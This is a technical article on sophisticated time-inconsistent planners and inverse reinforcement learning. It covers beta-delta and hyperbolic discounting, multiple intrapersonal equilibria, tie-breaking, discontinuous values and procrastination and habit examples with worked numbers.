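# Multiple Solutions and Computational Difficulty in Models of Sophisticated Time-Inconsistent Planners

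## The planner as a game among successive selves

A person is time-inconsistent when the plan she prefers today differs from the plan she will prefer later, even though nothing unexpected happens in between. For example, someone resolves on Sunday to start a diet on Monday, but on Monday would rather start on Tuesday. Economists have studied such preferences since the 1950s, mostly in work on saving. More recently, machine learning researchers have also become interested in them, because they want to infer people's values from their behavior.

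A sophisticated planner has time-inconsistent preferences but correctly predicts how she will act later, and she chooses her best present action given that prediction. The usual approach is to model her at each date as a separate player, called a self, and look for an equilibrium of the game among these selves. This makes her harder to study than a planner with stable preferences, who only has to solve a maximisation problem. A game may have several equilibria, an equilibrium may change abruptly when a payoff changes slightly, and finding one may take a great deal of computation. These problems matter to anyone trying to infer her utilities from her behaviour.

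### Discounting and the passage of time

The changes of preference here come from discounting, or giving later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The discount function d(t) is the weight a person now gives to a reward t periods away, with d(0) = 1. The value of a plan is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its weight.

Under exponential discounting, d(t) = δ^t, where the long-run discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. Each further period of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the first period of delay halves the weight, while the tenth reduces the remaining weight by only about 9%.

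Economists often prefer a simpler function with much the same shape, the β-δ or quasi-hyperbolic function, whose weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, .... It is exponential except for one extra factor β, the present bias, which is below 1 and applies to everything after the current period. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, plotted it with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Moving a reward from now to the next period reduces its weight by 41%, and each further period of delay reduces it by 1%. Harris and Laibson, in *Instantaneous Gratification*, describe this as a gap between a short-run discount rate of −ln(βδ) and a long-run rate of −ln δ. For Laibson's numbers, these are about 52% and 1% per period.

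Among discount functions that depend only on the distance from the present, only the exponential keeps preferences consistent. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved this in continuous time, and the discrete-time argument is short. Let d(n) be the weight on a reward n periods away, with d(0) = 1. The weight of a reward n + 1 periods away relative to one n periods away is d(n + 1)/d(n). One period later, the relative weight of the same two rewards is d(n)/d(n − 1). If the person is to keep the same ranking of plans, whatever rewards they contain, these ratios must be equal for every n. The weight must therefore fall by a constant ratio δ each period, which gives d(n) = δ^n. Strotz called this the "harmony case", in which somebody who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will still want that division in 1957. With β-δ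 weights, the weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is δ when seen from 1956 but drops to βδ in 1957, so she then wants to consume more immediately than she had planned.

Preferences tied to calendar dates do not make plans inconsistent. In Strotz's example, a man looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and it remains his birthday as the day approaches. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson 2007) gives the general condition for consistency. Plans made at different dates agree if and only if the weight given at date t to date s has the form σ(s)/σ(t), where σ depends only on the date. Exponential weights are the only ones that meet this condition and also depend only on the distance s − t.

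### A gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025) give a small example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. If she buys the membership, in the next period she can exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. If she exercises, she receives a reward of 30 from the benefits one period later. Her discount function is 1/(1 + t).

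At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going home is worth 0, and buying a membership without using it is worth −1, so the best plan is to buy and exercise. One period later, she has already paid for the membership. Exercising is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The weight on the effort has doubled, from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefit has risen only from 1/3 to 1/2.

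What she does depends on how she handles this reversal. A resolute planner sticks to her initial ranking, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner chooses the plan she likes best at each date and takes its first step as if her later selves will carry out the rest. She buys the membership but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated planner reasons backward from the last decision. She sees that she would not exercise and that the membership would be a waste of money, so she doesn't buy it.

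| Planner | At the start | With a membership | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys | exercises | 1 |
| Naive | buys | goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home | would go home | 0 |

Under exponential discounting, as Skalse and Abate prove, the three kinds of planner coincide with one another and with the ordinary optimal planner.

The resolute outcome normally requires some outside means of binding oneself. Strotz called this the strategy of precommitment and gave a mild example from his own life. He had his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. Without such a device, a person who can predict her own behavior is left with what he called consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those she will actually follow. Consistent planning serves her better than naivety in the gym example,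 but not in every case. *Who Are I*, a survey of the field by He and Zhou (2021), cites a 1999 result of O'Donoghue and Rabin on choosing when to take an immediate reward. The sophisticated planner there is more inclined than the naive one to take the reward too early, and ends up with lower long-run utility.

### Intrapersonal equilibrium

Consistent planning can be defined exactly as an equilibrium. A rule that names an action for every date and every state the person might be in is an intrapersonal equilibrium if each action it names is the best one for the self then in charge, given that all later selves follow the rule. Skalse and Abate write this condition with a Q-function, Q^π(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and following the rule π afterwards. A sophisticated π selects only actions that maximise Q^π, so it must be optimal under values that themselves depend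 on π.

The condition also applies to situations that never arise. In the gym example, the sophisticated planner never holds a membership, but the rule must still specify what she would do with one because the first self's decision depends on it. Game theorists call an equilibrium with this property subgame-perfect. The condition tests only whether a single self could gain by changing her own action. The first self would be better off if she could change both her own action and her successor's, but she controls only her own.

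Strotz wrote that "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who control a family estate in turn, each with his own favourites. In his continuous-time solution, the sophisticated planner acts like an exponential discounter whose discount rate equals the rate at which her true discount function is falling at the present moment. Tyson recounts that Pollak found this analysis defective in 1968, and that Pollak apparently also introduced the terms "naive" and "sophisticated". Peleg and Yaari in 1973 and Goldman in 1980 continued the work of correcting it, which became a long debate over what should count as an equilibrium among selves.

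Pollak also found that if utility is logarithmic and additive over time, the naive and sophisticated consumption plans are the same whatever the discounting. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* takes this result as a starting point. In this case, researchers can't tell from a person's spending whether that person is naive or sophisticated.

The β-δ weights have a separate origin in Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), where the players are successive generations with a limited concern for their descendants. Laibson applied the same formula to selves instead of generations. In his model, a consumption problem with T periods becomes a game with T players, and he looks for its subgame-perfect equilibria. Most applied work since has followed him. Tyson complains that sophistication became the standard assumption largely because Laibson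 described it as standard, with little comparison to naivety in the problems being studied. *Instantaneous Gratification* lists two significant drawbacks of the β-δ model: it does not scale with the length of the period, and it introduces strategic considerations among the selves.

### From behaviour back to utilities

Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, infers utilities from behaviour. It does this by inverting a behavioural model, which maps each possible set of utilities to the behaviour of a person who has them.

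Suppose an observer knows everything about the gym problem except the enjoyment, E. A member exercises if −16 + E/2 is positive, which means E is above 32. Viewed from the start, buying and then exercising is worth −9 + E/3, which is positive if E is above 27, so a resolute planner buys and exercises above that value. A naive planner also buys if E is above 27 but exercises only if E is above 32. A sophisticated planner buys and exercises if E is above 32 and otherwise does neither.

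Now the observer sees someone go home without a membership. If he takes her for resolute or naive, he concludes that E is at most 27. If he takes her for sophisticated, he can conclude only that E is at most 32. The first conclusion is false for the person in the original example, whose E is 30. The observer has mistaken her reluctance to waste money on a membership for evidence that she cares little about the benefits of exercise. Even the right model gives only a bound, since the one observed choice fits every E up to 32. Skalse and Abate stress that some ambiguity of this kind remains even with unlimited data. The identified set is the set of parameter values that no amount of data could tell apart.

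Real people also make mistakes, and a model that rules some actions out entirely cannot explain data in which someone takes one of them. Researchers therefore model choices as probabilistic. A common model of an ordinary planner makes the probability of action a in state s proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the Q-function of optimal behaviour and α, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the planner favours better actions. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the data as a function of the utilities. The researcher then looks for utilities that make the likelihood high, or combines it with a prior.

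This works well only if the map from utilities to behaviour meets four requirements: a solution must exist for every set of utilities under consideration, it must be unique, it must change smoothly as the utilities change, and a computer must be able to find it. Apart from some kinks in Q*, an ordinary planner with finitely many states and actions and a fixed last period meets all four, but a sophisticated planner can fail any of them.

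Whether a solution exists is the least serious concern. Skalse and Abate prove that a sophisticated policy always exists when the problem must end within a fixed number of steps, and that it can be deterministic and depend only on the current state. The guarantees are weaker for problems without such a limit. The likelihood is undefined for any utility function that has no solution.

A sophisticated planner can have several equilibria with different values. An ordinary planner may also have several optimal policies, because actions can tie, but they all share a single Q*. If tomorrow's self is indifferent between two continuations, today's self weighs their outcomes in the same proportions and is indifferent too, so the value of reaching that choice does not depend on how the tie is broken. A sophisticated planner's selves may weigh the outcomes differently. Suppose E is exactly 32. A member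 then values exercising at −16 + 32/2 = 0, the same as going home. The first self values buying at −1 − 8 + 32/3, or about 1.67, if the member will exercise, and at −1 if not. Both "buy, then exercise" and "go home, and go home even with a membership" are therefore intrapersonal equilibria. With the same utilities, the model predicts two opposite first choices, and the likelihood is not uniquely defined until the researcher adds a selection rule, an assumption about which equilibrium the selves play.

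The same example fails the test of smoothness. Buying is worth −1 to the first self when E is just below 32 and about 1.67 when E is just above it. If her choice probabilities follow the exponential formula with α = 1, and she expects her later self to choose without error, the probability that she buys jumps from 0.27 to 0.84. An observed purchase is then three times as likely under an E of 32.1 as under 31.9, although the person is almost the same in both cases. For an ordinary planner, the value of buying would change slope at the point of indifference but would not jump.

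This also happens outside toy problems. Laibson found that in his saving model the self two periods before the last can have a discontinuous strategy, which makes the payoffs of the self before her discontinuous too. For that earlier self and those before her, the usual method of setting marginal costs equal to marginal benefits no longer identifies the equilibrium. Laibson eliminated the discontinuities by restricting the path of labour income.

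Two steps of backward reasoning solve the gym example. Estimation, however, requires solving the game again for each candidate set of utilities, often many thousands of times. In larger problems, the solver may stop before reaching an equilibrium or find different equilibria for neighbouring candidates. Either way, the solver introduces irregularities into the likelihood, and a researcher who does not check for them can easily mistake them for facts about the person.

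## Solving a problem with a known last period

Backward induction, the method that solved the gym example, works for any problem with finitely many states and actions and a fixed last period. A variant of Kuhn's theorem, which *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) applies to time-inconsistent agents, guarantees that the method finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The method takes the last period as given, but in some problems moving the last period changes what the planner does from the start.

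### Two values for every state

An exponential planner needs only one number for each date and state, the value of the best plan from there on. She uses it to choose what to do at that date and, at earlier dates, to judge what reaching that state is worth. A β-δ planner needs two numbers because the self in charge at date t weights date t + 1 by βδ relative to date t, while every earlier self weights it by δ.

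Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, write the solution with two recursions. Leaving out the random shocks in their model, let u(t, x, a) be the reward for action a in state x at date t, let x′ be the next state, and let E be the expectation over x′. The choice value, which decides what the current self does, is

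w(t, x, a) = u(t, x, a) + βδ E[v(t + 1, x′)].

The self picks the action a* with the highest choice value. The long-run value, which the solver passes back to earlier selves, is

v(t, x) = u(t, x, a*) + δ E[v(t + 1, x′)].

No period follows the last one, so the self in that period takes the action with the largest immediate reward, and that reward is the long-run value. The solver then moves back one date and computes w for every state and action. For each state, it records the action with the highest w and computes v for that action. It repeats these steps until it reaches the first date.

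*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) adapts an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin that shows why the two values must stay separate. A person has to finish a report on Thursday, Friday or Saturday, and the cost of the work rises each day. Suppose the costs are 1, 1.5 and 2.25, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

| Day | Choice value of working | Choice value of waiting | Action | Long-run value |
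|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | −2.25 | not possible | works | −2.25 |
| Friday | −1.5 | 0.5 × −2.25 = −1.125 | waits | −2.25 |
| Thursday | −1 | 0.5 × −2.25 = −1.125 | works | −1 |

On Friday she would wait, because she counts only half of Saturday's cost. On Thursday she foresees this and does the work at once. A programmer who adapts code for an ordinary planner might pass back Friday's choice value of −1.125 instead of the long-run value of −2.25. This would apply β twice to Saturday's cost. Waiting on Thursday would then appear to cost only 0.5625, and the program would wrongly predict that she waits.

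Computing the long-run value as well adds almost no work. With J states, K actions and T dates, computing the expected next value for every action takes at most (T − 1)KJ² multiplications, the same as for an exponential planner. The long-run value can be computed from the expectation already found for the chosen action, with only one more multiplication per date and state. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 50 dates, the total is 245 million multiplications, plus 49,000 for the second recursion. If each action leads to only a few possible states, both planners' problems take far fewer multiplications.

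Kleinberg and his co-authors study the special case in which δ = 1 and the person moves through a network of tasks without returning to one. They multiply present costs by b instead of multiplying future costs by β, which is the same model with b = 1/β. They show that a computer can find the person's path in time proportional to the size of the network, even when the person may give up partway.

### Other discount functions

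One long-run value is enough for β-δ discounting because all earlier selves agree about the relative weights of later dates. The self one period before date t gives weights βδ, βδ², βδ³ to the rewards at t, t + 1 and t + 2. The self before her gives weights βδ², βδ³, βδ⁴, which are the same weights multiplied by δ. With hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + k) for a delay of k periods, the two selves' weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, which are not proportional.

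The solver therefore needs a separate value for each delay. Skalse and Abate define such a value as the worth of following a rule from a given state when discounting starts n periods in. If V(t, x, n) is this value and d(n) the weight on a reward n periods away, then

V(t, x, n) = d(n) u(t, x, a*) + E[V(t + 1, x′, n + 1)].

The self at date t chooses the action that maximises u(t, x, a) + E[V(t + 1, x′, 1)]. Each state at date t has one value for each of the t − 1 earlier selves, so the solver fills T(T − 1)/2 tables of values instead of T − 1. In the example with 50 dates, it fills 1,225 tables instead of 49, and the number of multiplications rises from 245 million to about 1.4 billion. The work still grows only with the square of the number of dates.

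Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, let the weight depend on the person's present age as well as on the delay, for example because her beliefs about survival change as she gets older. Their recursion has a separate marginal value of future wealth for each earlier self. In the β-δ case, these separate values aren't needed, because two successive selves put the same marginal value on wealth in the periods after both of them.

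### One solution, up to ties

Abbring and colleagues state that the equilibrium of their finite problem exists and is unique "up to the resolution of ties". If only one action has the highest choice value in each state at each date, there is exactly one intrapersonal equilibrium. The last self has only one best action, which determines the values facing the self before her. That self then also has only one best action, and so on back to the first date. If several actions tie at any point, each way of breaking the tie produces its own continuation of the recursion, and every equilibrium arises in this way.

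Groneck and colleagues study a saving problem in which no tie can occur. Each self divides her wealth between consumption and saving, and the curvature of her utility function gives her a single best fraction to consume, whatever her wealth. The equilibrium is therefore unique for any positive discount weights.

When ties occur, equilibria that are the same "up to ties" can vary more than it may seem. Two equilibria can differ even at dates when nobody is indifferent, as they do at the first choice in the gym example when enjoyment is exactly 32. An indifferent self can also randomise, or break the tie differently depending on how she reached the state.

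### Crossroads

Skalse and Abate use an example called Crossroads to show how much depends on a tie. The discount function is 1/(1 + t). At the start, the planner can go right and receive 1/2 immediately, or go left and receive nothing yet. If she goes left, her next self can go right and receive 1 immediately, or go left and receive 2 one period later.

The later self is indifferent, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. The first self is not. Seen from the start, the reward of 1 is one period away and worth 1/2, while the reward of 2 is two periods away and worth 2/3. If the later self goes right with probability p, then going left at the start is worth

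p/2 + 2(1 − p)/3 = 2/3 − p/6.

This is above 1/2 unless p = 1. The first self must therefore go left if the later self might also go left. If the later self is certain to go right, both first actions are worth 1/2 and the first self may choose either. "Always left" and "always right" are thus both sophisticated policies, but the first step left is worth 2/3 under "always left" and 1/2 under "always right".

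Averaging the two policies gives a policy in which each self goes left or right with equal probability. Under this policy, going left at the start is worth 7/12 and going right is worth 6/12, but the first self still goes right half the time, so the policy is not sophisticated. For an ordinary planner, any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal, because a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only actions that maximise Q*. Skalse and Abate conclude that, in general, no function can pick out the sophisticated policies in this way. A researcher whose solver returns two equilibria therefore cannot assume that their average is also an equilibrium.

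### The canonical policy

Skalse and Abate add a selection rule to obtain a single Q-function. They call a sophisticated policy canonical if it depends only on the current state and gives equal probability to all actions tied for best in that state. They prove by backward induction that every problem with a bounded length has exactly one canonical policy. Under this rule, the later self in Crossroads goes each way with probability 1/2, which makes the first step left worth 7/12, so the first self goes left for certain.

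This makes the model's prediction well defined, but only by assumption. "Always right" is still an equilibrium, although its first action does not maximise the canonical Q-function. The rule also depends on how the researcher lists the actions. Suppose the later self has two identical ways of going right. If she mixes evenly over her three actions, she goes right with probability 2/3, and the first step left is worth 5/9 instead of 7/12, even though nothing about the person or her opportunities has changed.

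Ties matter even though a small change in almost any reward breaks them, because the value jumps as the rewards pass through the tie. In Crossroads, the later self goes left if the delayed reward is slightly above 2 and right if it is slightly below. The table shows the value of the first step left under the canonical policy and, for comparison, the value for an exponential planner with δ = 1/2, whose later self is indifferent at the same point.

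| Delayed reward | Later self | Value under 1/(1 + t) | Value under exponential discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | goes right | 0.500 | 0.5000 |
| 2.00 | mixes evenly | 0.583 | 0.5000 |
| 2.01 | goes left | 0.670 | 0.5025 |

As the delayed reward approaches 2, where the tie occurs, the hyperbolic value approaches 1/2 from below and 2/3 from above. The canonical rule sets the value only at the tie itself, so neither it nor any other tie-breaking rule can remove the jump. If going right at the start paid 0.6 instead of 0.5, the first self would switch from right to left as the delayed reward rose past 2.

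The exponential planner's value changes slope at the tie but does not jump. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), an analysis of reinforcement learning for language models, gives the standard result for exponential planners with no last period. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal action value changes by more than ε/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, changing rewards by up to 0.01 moves the values by at most 0.1.

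An exponential planner's actions can still change abruptly. Xu proves that this happens even if the planner chooses with equal probability among her best actions, since a tiny change in the rewards can raise the probability of one of m tied actions from 1/m to 1. Her choice probabilities become continuous if they depend smoothly on Q*. For a sophisticated planner, adding noise only to the current choice doesn't remove the jumps, because the Q-function itself jumps.

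### How a jump reaches earlier choices

For a β-δ planner, the size of the jump follows from a way in which Abbring and colleagues rewrite the long-run value. Without their random shocks, it is

v(t, x) = max over a of w(t, x, a) + (1 − β)δ E[v(t + 1, x′)],

where the expectation is for the action the self actually takes. If later behaviour stays the same, the maximum changes continuously with the rewards. The remaining term jumps when the self switches to an action with a different continuation value. At a tie, the jump is (1 − β)δ times the difference between the two continuation values. It disappears when β = 1. Otherwise, the long-run value rises when the self switches to the more patient action, the one with more to come later.

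A rise at one date can make the first self worse off, because an intermediate self may react to it. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with b = 2, or β = 0.5, in which a person receives a reward only if she finishes a project. Starting costs 3. She can then finish directly at a cost of 3, or take a detour that costs nothing at that step but 5 at the next. She can give up at any stage.

If the reward is 9, the last self wouldn't complete the detour, since its last step feels like a cost of 10. The middle self therefore finishes directly. The first self perceives a total cost of 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 and is just willing to start. At a reward of 10, the last self becomes willing to complete the detour. The middle self now prefers it, because it feels like a cost of 5 instead of 6. The first self foresees this, perceives a cost of 2 × 3 + 5 = 11, and doesn't start. At a reward of 11, the first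 self starts and the middle self takes the detour.

The person thus completes the project if the reward is at least 9 but below 10, or if it is at least 11. An observer who sees her complete it cannot summarise what he has learned about the reward as a single lower bound. He could do so for a planner without present bias, who completes the project whenever the reward is at least 6. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct networks in which the number of separate reward intervals that motivate the person grows exponentially with the size of the network. Solving the game for one reward takes little computation, but listing every reward at which the behaviour changes may take a great deal.

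Estimates of present bias can have the same problem. In another of their networks, the person can take a route that costs 3 and then 2, or start down a different road at a cost of 1. On that road, she can finish at a cost of 5, or take a free step that leaves her with a final cost of 49. She takes the first route if β is above 2/3. If β is between about 0.102 and 2/3, she takes the other road and finishes at a cost of 5. If β is between about 0.043 and 0.102, she takes the first route, because she knows that on the other road she would put off finishing and end up with the cost of 49. For a naive planner, by contrast, the values of β that produce any given path always form a single interval.

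### Finding near-ties

A researcher can look for these jumps during the backward pass by recording the margin and the stake at each date and state. The margin is the choice value of the best action minus that of the runner-up. The stake is how much the long-run value would change if the self took the runner-up instead. With a general discount function, there is a stake for each delay. A small margin with a large stake signals a possible jump. Recording these numbers adds little work because the solver has already computed the expected next values for every action.

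The search for ties must include states the person never visits, such as holding a membership in the gym example, because a program that checks only the states in the data would miss any there.

How small a margin is too small depends on the uncertainty about the rewards. Suppose each reward could be wrong by up to ε and n periods remain after the current one. If later behaviour stays the same, the difference between two choice values changes by at most

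2ε[1 + βδ(1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹)].

If the margin exceeds this bound at every date and in every state, no self changes her action anywhere in that range of rewards, so the equilibrium stays the same and its values change continuously. With β = 0.6, δ = 0.99, ten periods to go and an ε of 0.01, the required margin is about 0.13. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a state that fails it needs a closer look, though the action there may not change either.

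For that closer look, the researcher can set the relevant reward above and then below the value that produces the tie, solving the game each time, as in the Crossroads table. He should first check how the program handles equality. Many routines return the first of several equally good actions, so reordering the list of actions can change which equilibrium the program finds. Rounding errors can also break a tie that is exact on paper. Treating actions as tied when their values are within a small tolerance makes the program less sensitive to rounding, but it replaces the single jump with smaller jumps at the edges of the tolerance.

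Solving the game on a coarse grid of rewards can miss a change in behavior. In the project example, the person finishes at rewards of 9 and 11 but refuses to start at 10, so a grid that skips 10 misses the refusal. The researcher can use the margins to find it. At a reward of 9, the last step of the detour is exactly 1 short of being worthwhile, so the researcher knows to solve the game again at 10.

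## Problems with no last period

Backward induction has to start from a last period, which many decision problems don't have. A person can put off a tedious job indefinitely, or keep up an exercise habit for as long as she likes. The definition of an intrapersonal equilibrium still applies, but with no final self, every choice depends on expectations about later ones. Several sets of expectations can turn out to be correct, even if no self is indifferent between two actions.

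### An unpleasant task

Suppose a task costs a person 25 on the day she does it, and each day of delay costs her another 10 on the following day. Her present bias β is 1/2 and δ is 1. Doing the task now feels like a cost of 25. Leaving it to her self d days later feels like a cost of (25 + 10d)/2 = 12.5 + 5d. She therefore acts now only if the task would otherwise wait at least 2.5 days, or three in whole days.

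The two simplest rules fail. If every self planned to do the task at once, today's self could leave it to tomorrow's self at a perceived cost of 17.5, so she would wait. If no self planned to do the task, the losses would mount without limit, so today's self would do it.

If the self on some day would act, the next self who would act must be at least three days later, because otherwise the first self would rather wait for her. The gap can't be four or more days, because the self on the day after the first would then face a wait of at least three days and would act. The selves who would act are therefore exactly three days apart, which leaves three equilibria.

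| Days on which a self would act | She finishes on | Cost as the first self sees it | Cost without present bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, … | day 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2, 5, 8, … | day 2 | 17.5 | 35 |
| 3, 6, 9, … | day 3 | 22.5 | 45 |

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, derive the same pattern in a model where finishing a task brings a stream of benefits instead of ending a stream of losses. A person who will tolerate a delay of at most two periods again has three equilibria, one for each possible starting day. A sophisticated planner may delay a little, but she never puts off a worthwhile task forever, because a self who expected endless delay would do the task immediately.

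None of the three equilibria is stationary, since in each the person acts on some days and waits on others although her situation is the same every day. A stationary strategy has to randomise. If every later self acts with probability p, the expected wait is 1/p days. Today's self is indifferent when 1/p = 2.5, so p = 0.4. She then delays the task by 1.5 days on average, and its expected cost without present bias is 40.

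O'Donoghue and Rabin describe this mixed equilibrium in a footnote and conjecture that it is the only one, but this example has others. Suppose the person acts with probability 0.8 on every second day and always waits on the days between. On a day when she might act, waiting means an expected delay of 2/0.8 = 2.5 days, so she is indifferent between acting and waiting. On a day between, the expected delay is 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.5 days, so she strictly prefers to wait. The same construction works in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model whenever the person would tolerate a delay of two periods.

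If all later selves act with probability 0.4, the first self is indifferent between acting and not acting, so every probability of acting on the first day, from 0 to 1, is part of some equilibrium.

One could let the first self choose among the equilibria, as *Time Consistent Discounting* suggests for a similar problem. In that problem, a planner can stop at date t for a reward of t/(t + 1) and counts only rewards in the current and next periods. There are two equilibria without randomisation, one that stops at odd dates and one that stops at even dates. The first self gets 1/2 from stopping at once and 2/3 if her successor stops, so the paper recommends the equilibrium that stops at even dates.

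But the second self can reason in the same way. She would get 2/3 from stopping but 3/4 if the third self stops, so she too would pick the equilibrium in which her successor stops. If every self chooses an equilibrium afresh, nobody ever stops. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude such reasoning by requiring "external consistency", which means that the person's belief about what she will do on a given day must be the same on all earlier days. All the selves must then follow a single choice of equilibrium.

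A small error in the person's beliefs can also keep her from ever acting. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person partially naive if she knows that her later selves will have a present bias but underestimates how strong it will be. In the task above, suppose her true β is 0.5 but she believes that from tomorrow it will be 0.56. A self with β = 0.56 would act rather than wait two days, since 0.56 × 45 = 25.2, which is more than 25. The person therefore expects a later self to act within two days, and she is willing to wait that long. She reasons the same way every day and never does the task. If she instead believes that β will be 0.55, she correctly expects a self to act every third day and finishes by day 3. The outcome changes at a belief of 5/9, or about 0.556.

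### Adding a deadline

Now suppose the person must do the task on day T if she hasn't already done it. Backward induction works again. The selves one and two days before the deadline wait, the self three days before it acts, and the pattern repeats back to the first day. No self is indifferent, so there is exactly one equilibrium. The remainder when T is divided by 3 determines which of the three cycles it follows.

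| Deadline | Days on which a self would act | She finishes on |
|---|---|---|
| day 10 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | day 1 |
| day 11 | 2, 5, 8, 11 | day 2 |
| day 12 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | day 3 |
| day 13 | 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 | day 1 |

Moving the deadline from day 10 to day 11 therefore makes her put off a task that she would otherwise do today. The effect doesn't fade as the deadline gets further away, so moving it from day 1,000 to day 1,001 also makes her put off the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin make this point with models of 1,007 and 1,008 periods, in which they say the person acts in periods 1 and 2 respectively. Counting back by threes from the last period, as their rule requires, gives periods 2 and 3 instead, but they are right that the timing depends on the horizon.

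A planner without present bias does the task on day 1 whether or not there is a deadline, because waiting only makes her worse off.

The task's cost, c, also affects the timing oddly. With everything else unchanged, a self acts if waiting would delay the task by at least c/10 days. The gap between the selves who would act is therefore c/10 days, rounded up to a whole number. With a deadline on day 10, this gives the following finishing dates.

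| Cost of the task | Gap in days | She finishes on |
|---|---|---|
| below 10 | 1 | day 1 |
| 10 to 20 | 2 | day 2 |
| 20 to 30 | 3 | day 1 |
| 30 to 40 | 4 | day 2 |
| 40 to 50 | 5 | day 5 |
| 50 to 60 | 6 | day 4 |
| 60 to 70 | 7 | day 3 |
| 70 to 80 | 8 | day 2 |
| 80 to 90 | 9 | day 1 |
| above 90 | 10 or more | day 10 |

She immediately does a task that costs 85 because she knows that if she waits, no later self will do it before the deadline. She leaves a task that costs 45 until day 5 because she can rely on her day-5 self to do it. Someone who sees her act on day 1 therefore can't conclude that the task had a low cost for her.

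Giving the model a last period far in the future replaces the multiple equilibria with a single prediction, but the predicted day then depends on the horizon the researcher chooses. O'Donoghue and Rabin instead treat a model with no last period as standing for a long problem of unspecified length, and they keep every equilibrium that some long horizon could produce. This includes the three cycles but excludes the mixed equilibria, because long finite problems don't normally produce them.

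### An exercise habit

In the unpleasant task, a self has less reason to act if she expects her successor to act. With a habit, that expectation gives her more reason to act, because keeping it up today is worth more if later selves will keep it up too.

Suppose a person receives a benefit of 1.5 in every period in which her exercise habit is alive. To keep it alive for the next period she must pay a cost of 1 now. If she doesn't pay, the habit dies for good, and she receives nothing from then on. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. If v is the long-run value of entering the next period with a live habit, continuing gains her

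−1 + βδv = −1 + 0.45v

compared with quitting. She continues if v is above 1/0.45, or about 2.22.

If all later selves continue, each period brings a net 0.5 forever, so v = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and continuing leaves her 1.25 better off. If later selves quit, the next self collects one more benefit and stops, so v = 1.5, and continuing leaves her 0.325 worse off. "Always continue" and "always quit" are therefore both stationary equilibria, with the same tastes and opportunities in each.

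There is also a stationary mixed equilibrium. If each self continues with probability p, then v = 1.5 + p(−1 + 0.9v). Setting v to 20/9, the value that makes a self indifferent, gives p = 13/18, or about 0.72.

In this mixed equilibrium, a larger benefit makes each self less likely to continue, the opposite of what one would expect. If the benefit is h instead of 1.5, the same calculation gives p = 20/9 − h, so raising the benefit from 1.5 to 2 lowers the probability of continuing from 0.72 to 0.22. This happens because v must stay at 20/9 to keep each self indifferent, so a greater chance that the habit ends must offset the larger benefit. The equilibrium is also fragile, because a self who thinks her successors are slightly more likely than 13/18 to continue will continue for certain, and one who thinks they are slightly less likely will quit.

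Every self who still has the habit prefers "always continue" to "always quit". The current self values "always continue" at 1.5 − 1 + 0.45 × 5 = 2.75 and "always quit" at 1.5. If she expects her successors to quit, she can't bring about the better equilibrium alone, because she controls only one period.

Both deterministic equilibria exist when the benefit h is between about 1.22 and 2.22, so the model doesn't determine whether she exercises in that range. The lower limit comes from "always continue", which requires 0.45(h − 1)/(1 − 0.9) to be at least 1, and the upper limit comes from "always quit", which requires 0.45h to be at most 1. A planner with β = 1 and the same δ has no such range, since she continues if 0.9h is above 1 and quits if it is below.

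The search for near-ties that works for problems with a last period doesn't detect this ambiguity. At a benefit of 1.5, the self in charge prefers continuing by 1.25 in one equilibrium and quitting by 0.325 in the other. Neither margin is close to a tie, so a program that finds one equilibrium and checks its margins won't flag a problem.

Adding a last period selects quitting. The last self gets nothing from keeping the habit alive, so she quits. The self before her then faces v = 1.5 and quits too, and so on back to the first. For a planner with β = 1, only the last self quits, and a longer horizon moves her further away, so a long finite problem approximates an endless one well. For the sophisticated planner, every self quits, so no finite horizon is long enough to produce "always continue".

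The researcher can reverse the result by assigning a value to a habit that the person still has after the last period. Every self continues if that value is above 20/9 and quits if it is below. With a terminal value of 2.2, the model predicts that the person quits on the first day, and with 2.3 it predicts that the person exercises to the end, even if that is 1,000 periods away. An ordinary planner's first action in such a long problem would be the same in both cases.

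### A temptation with random endings

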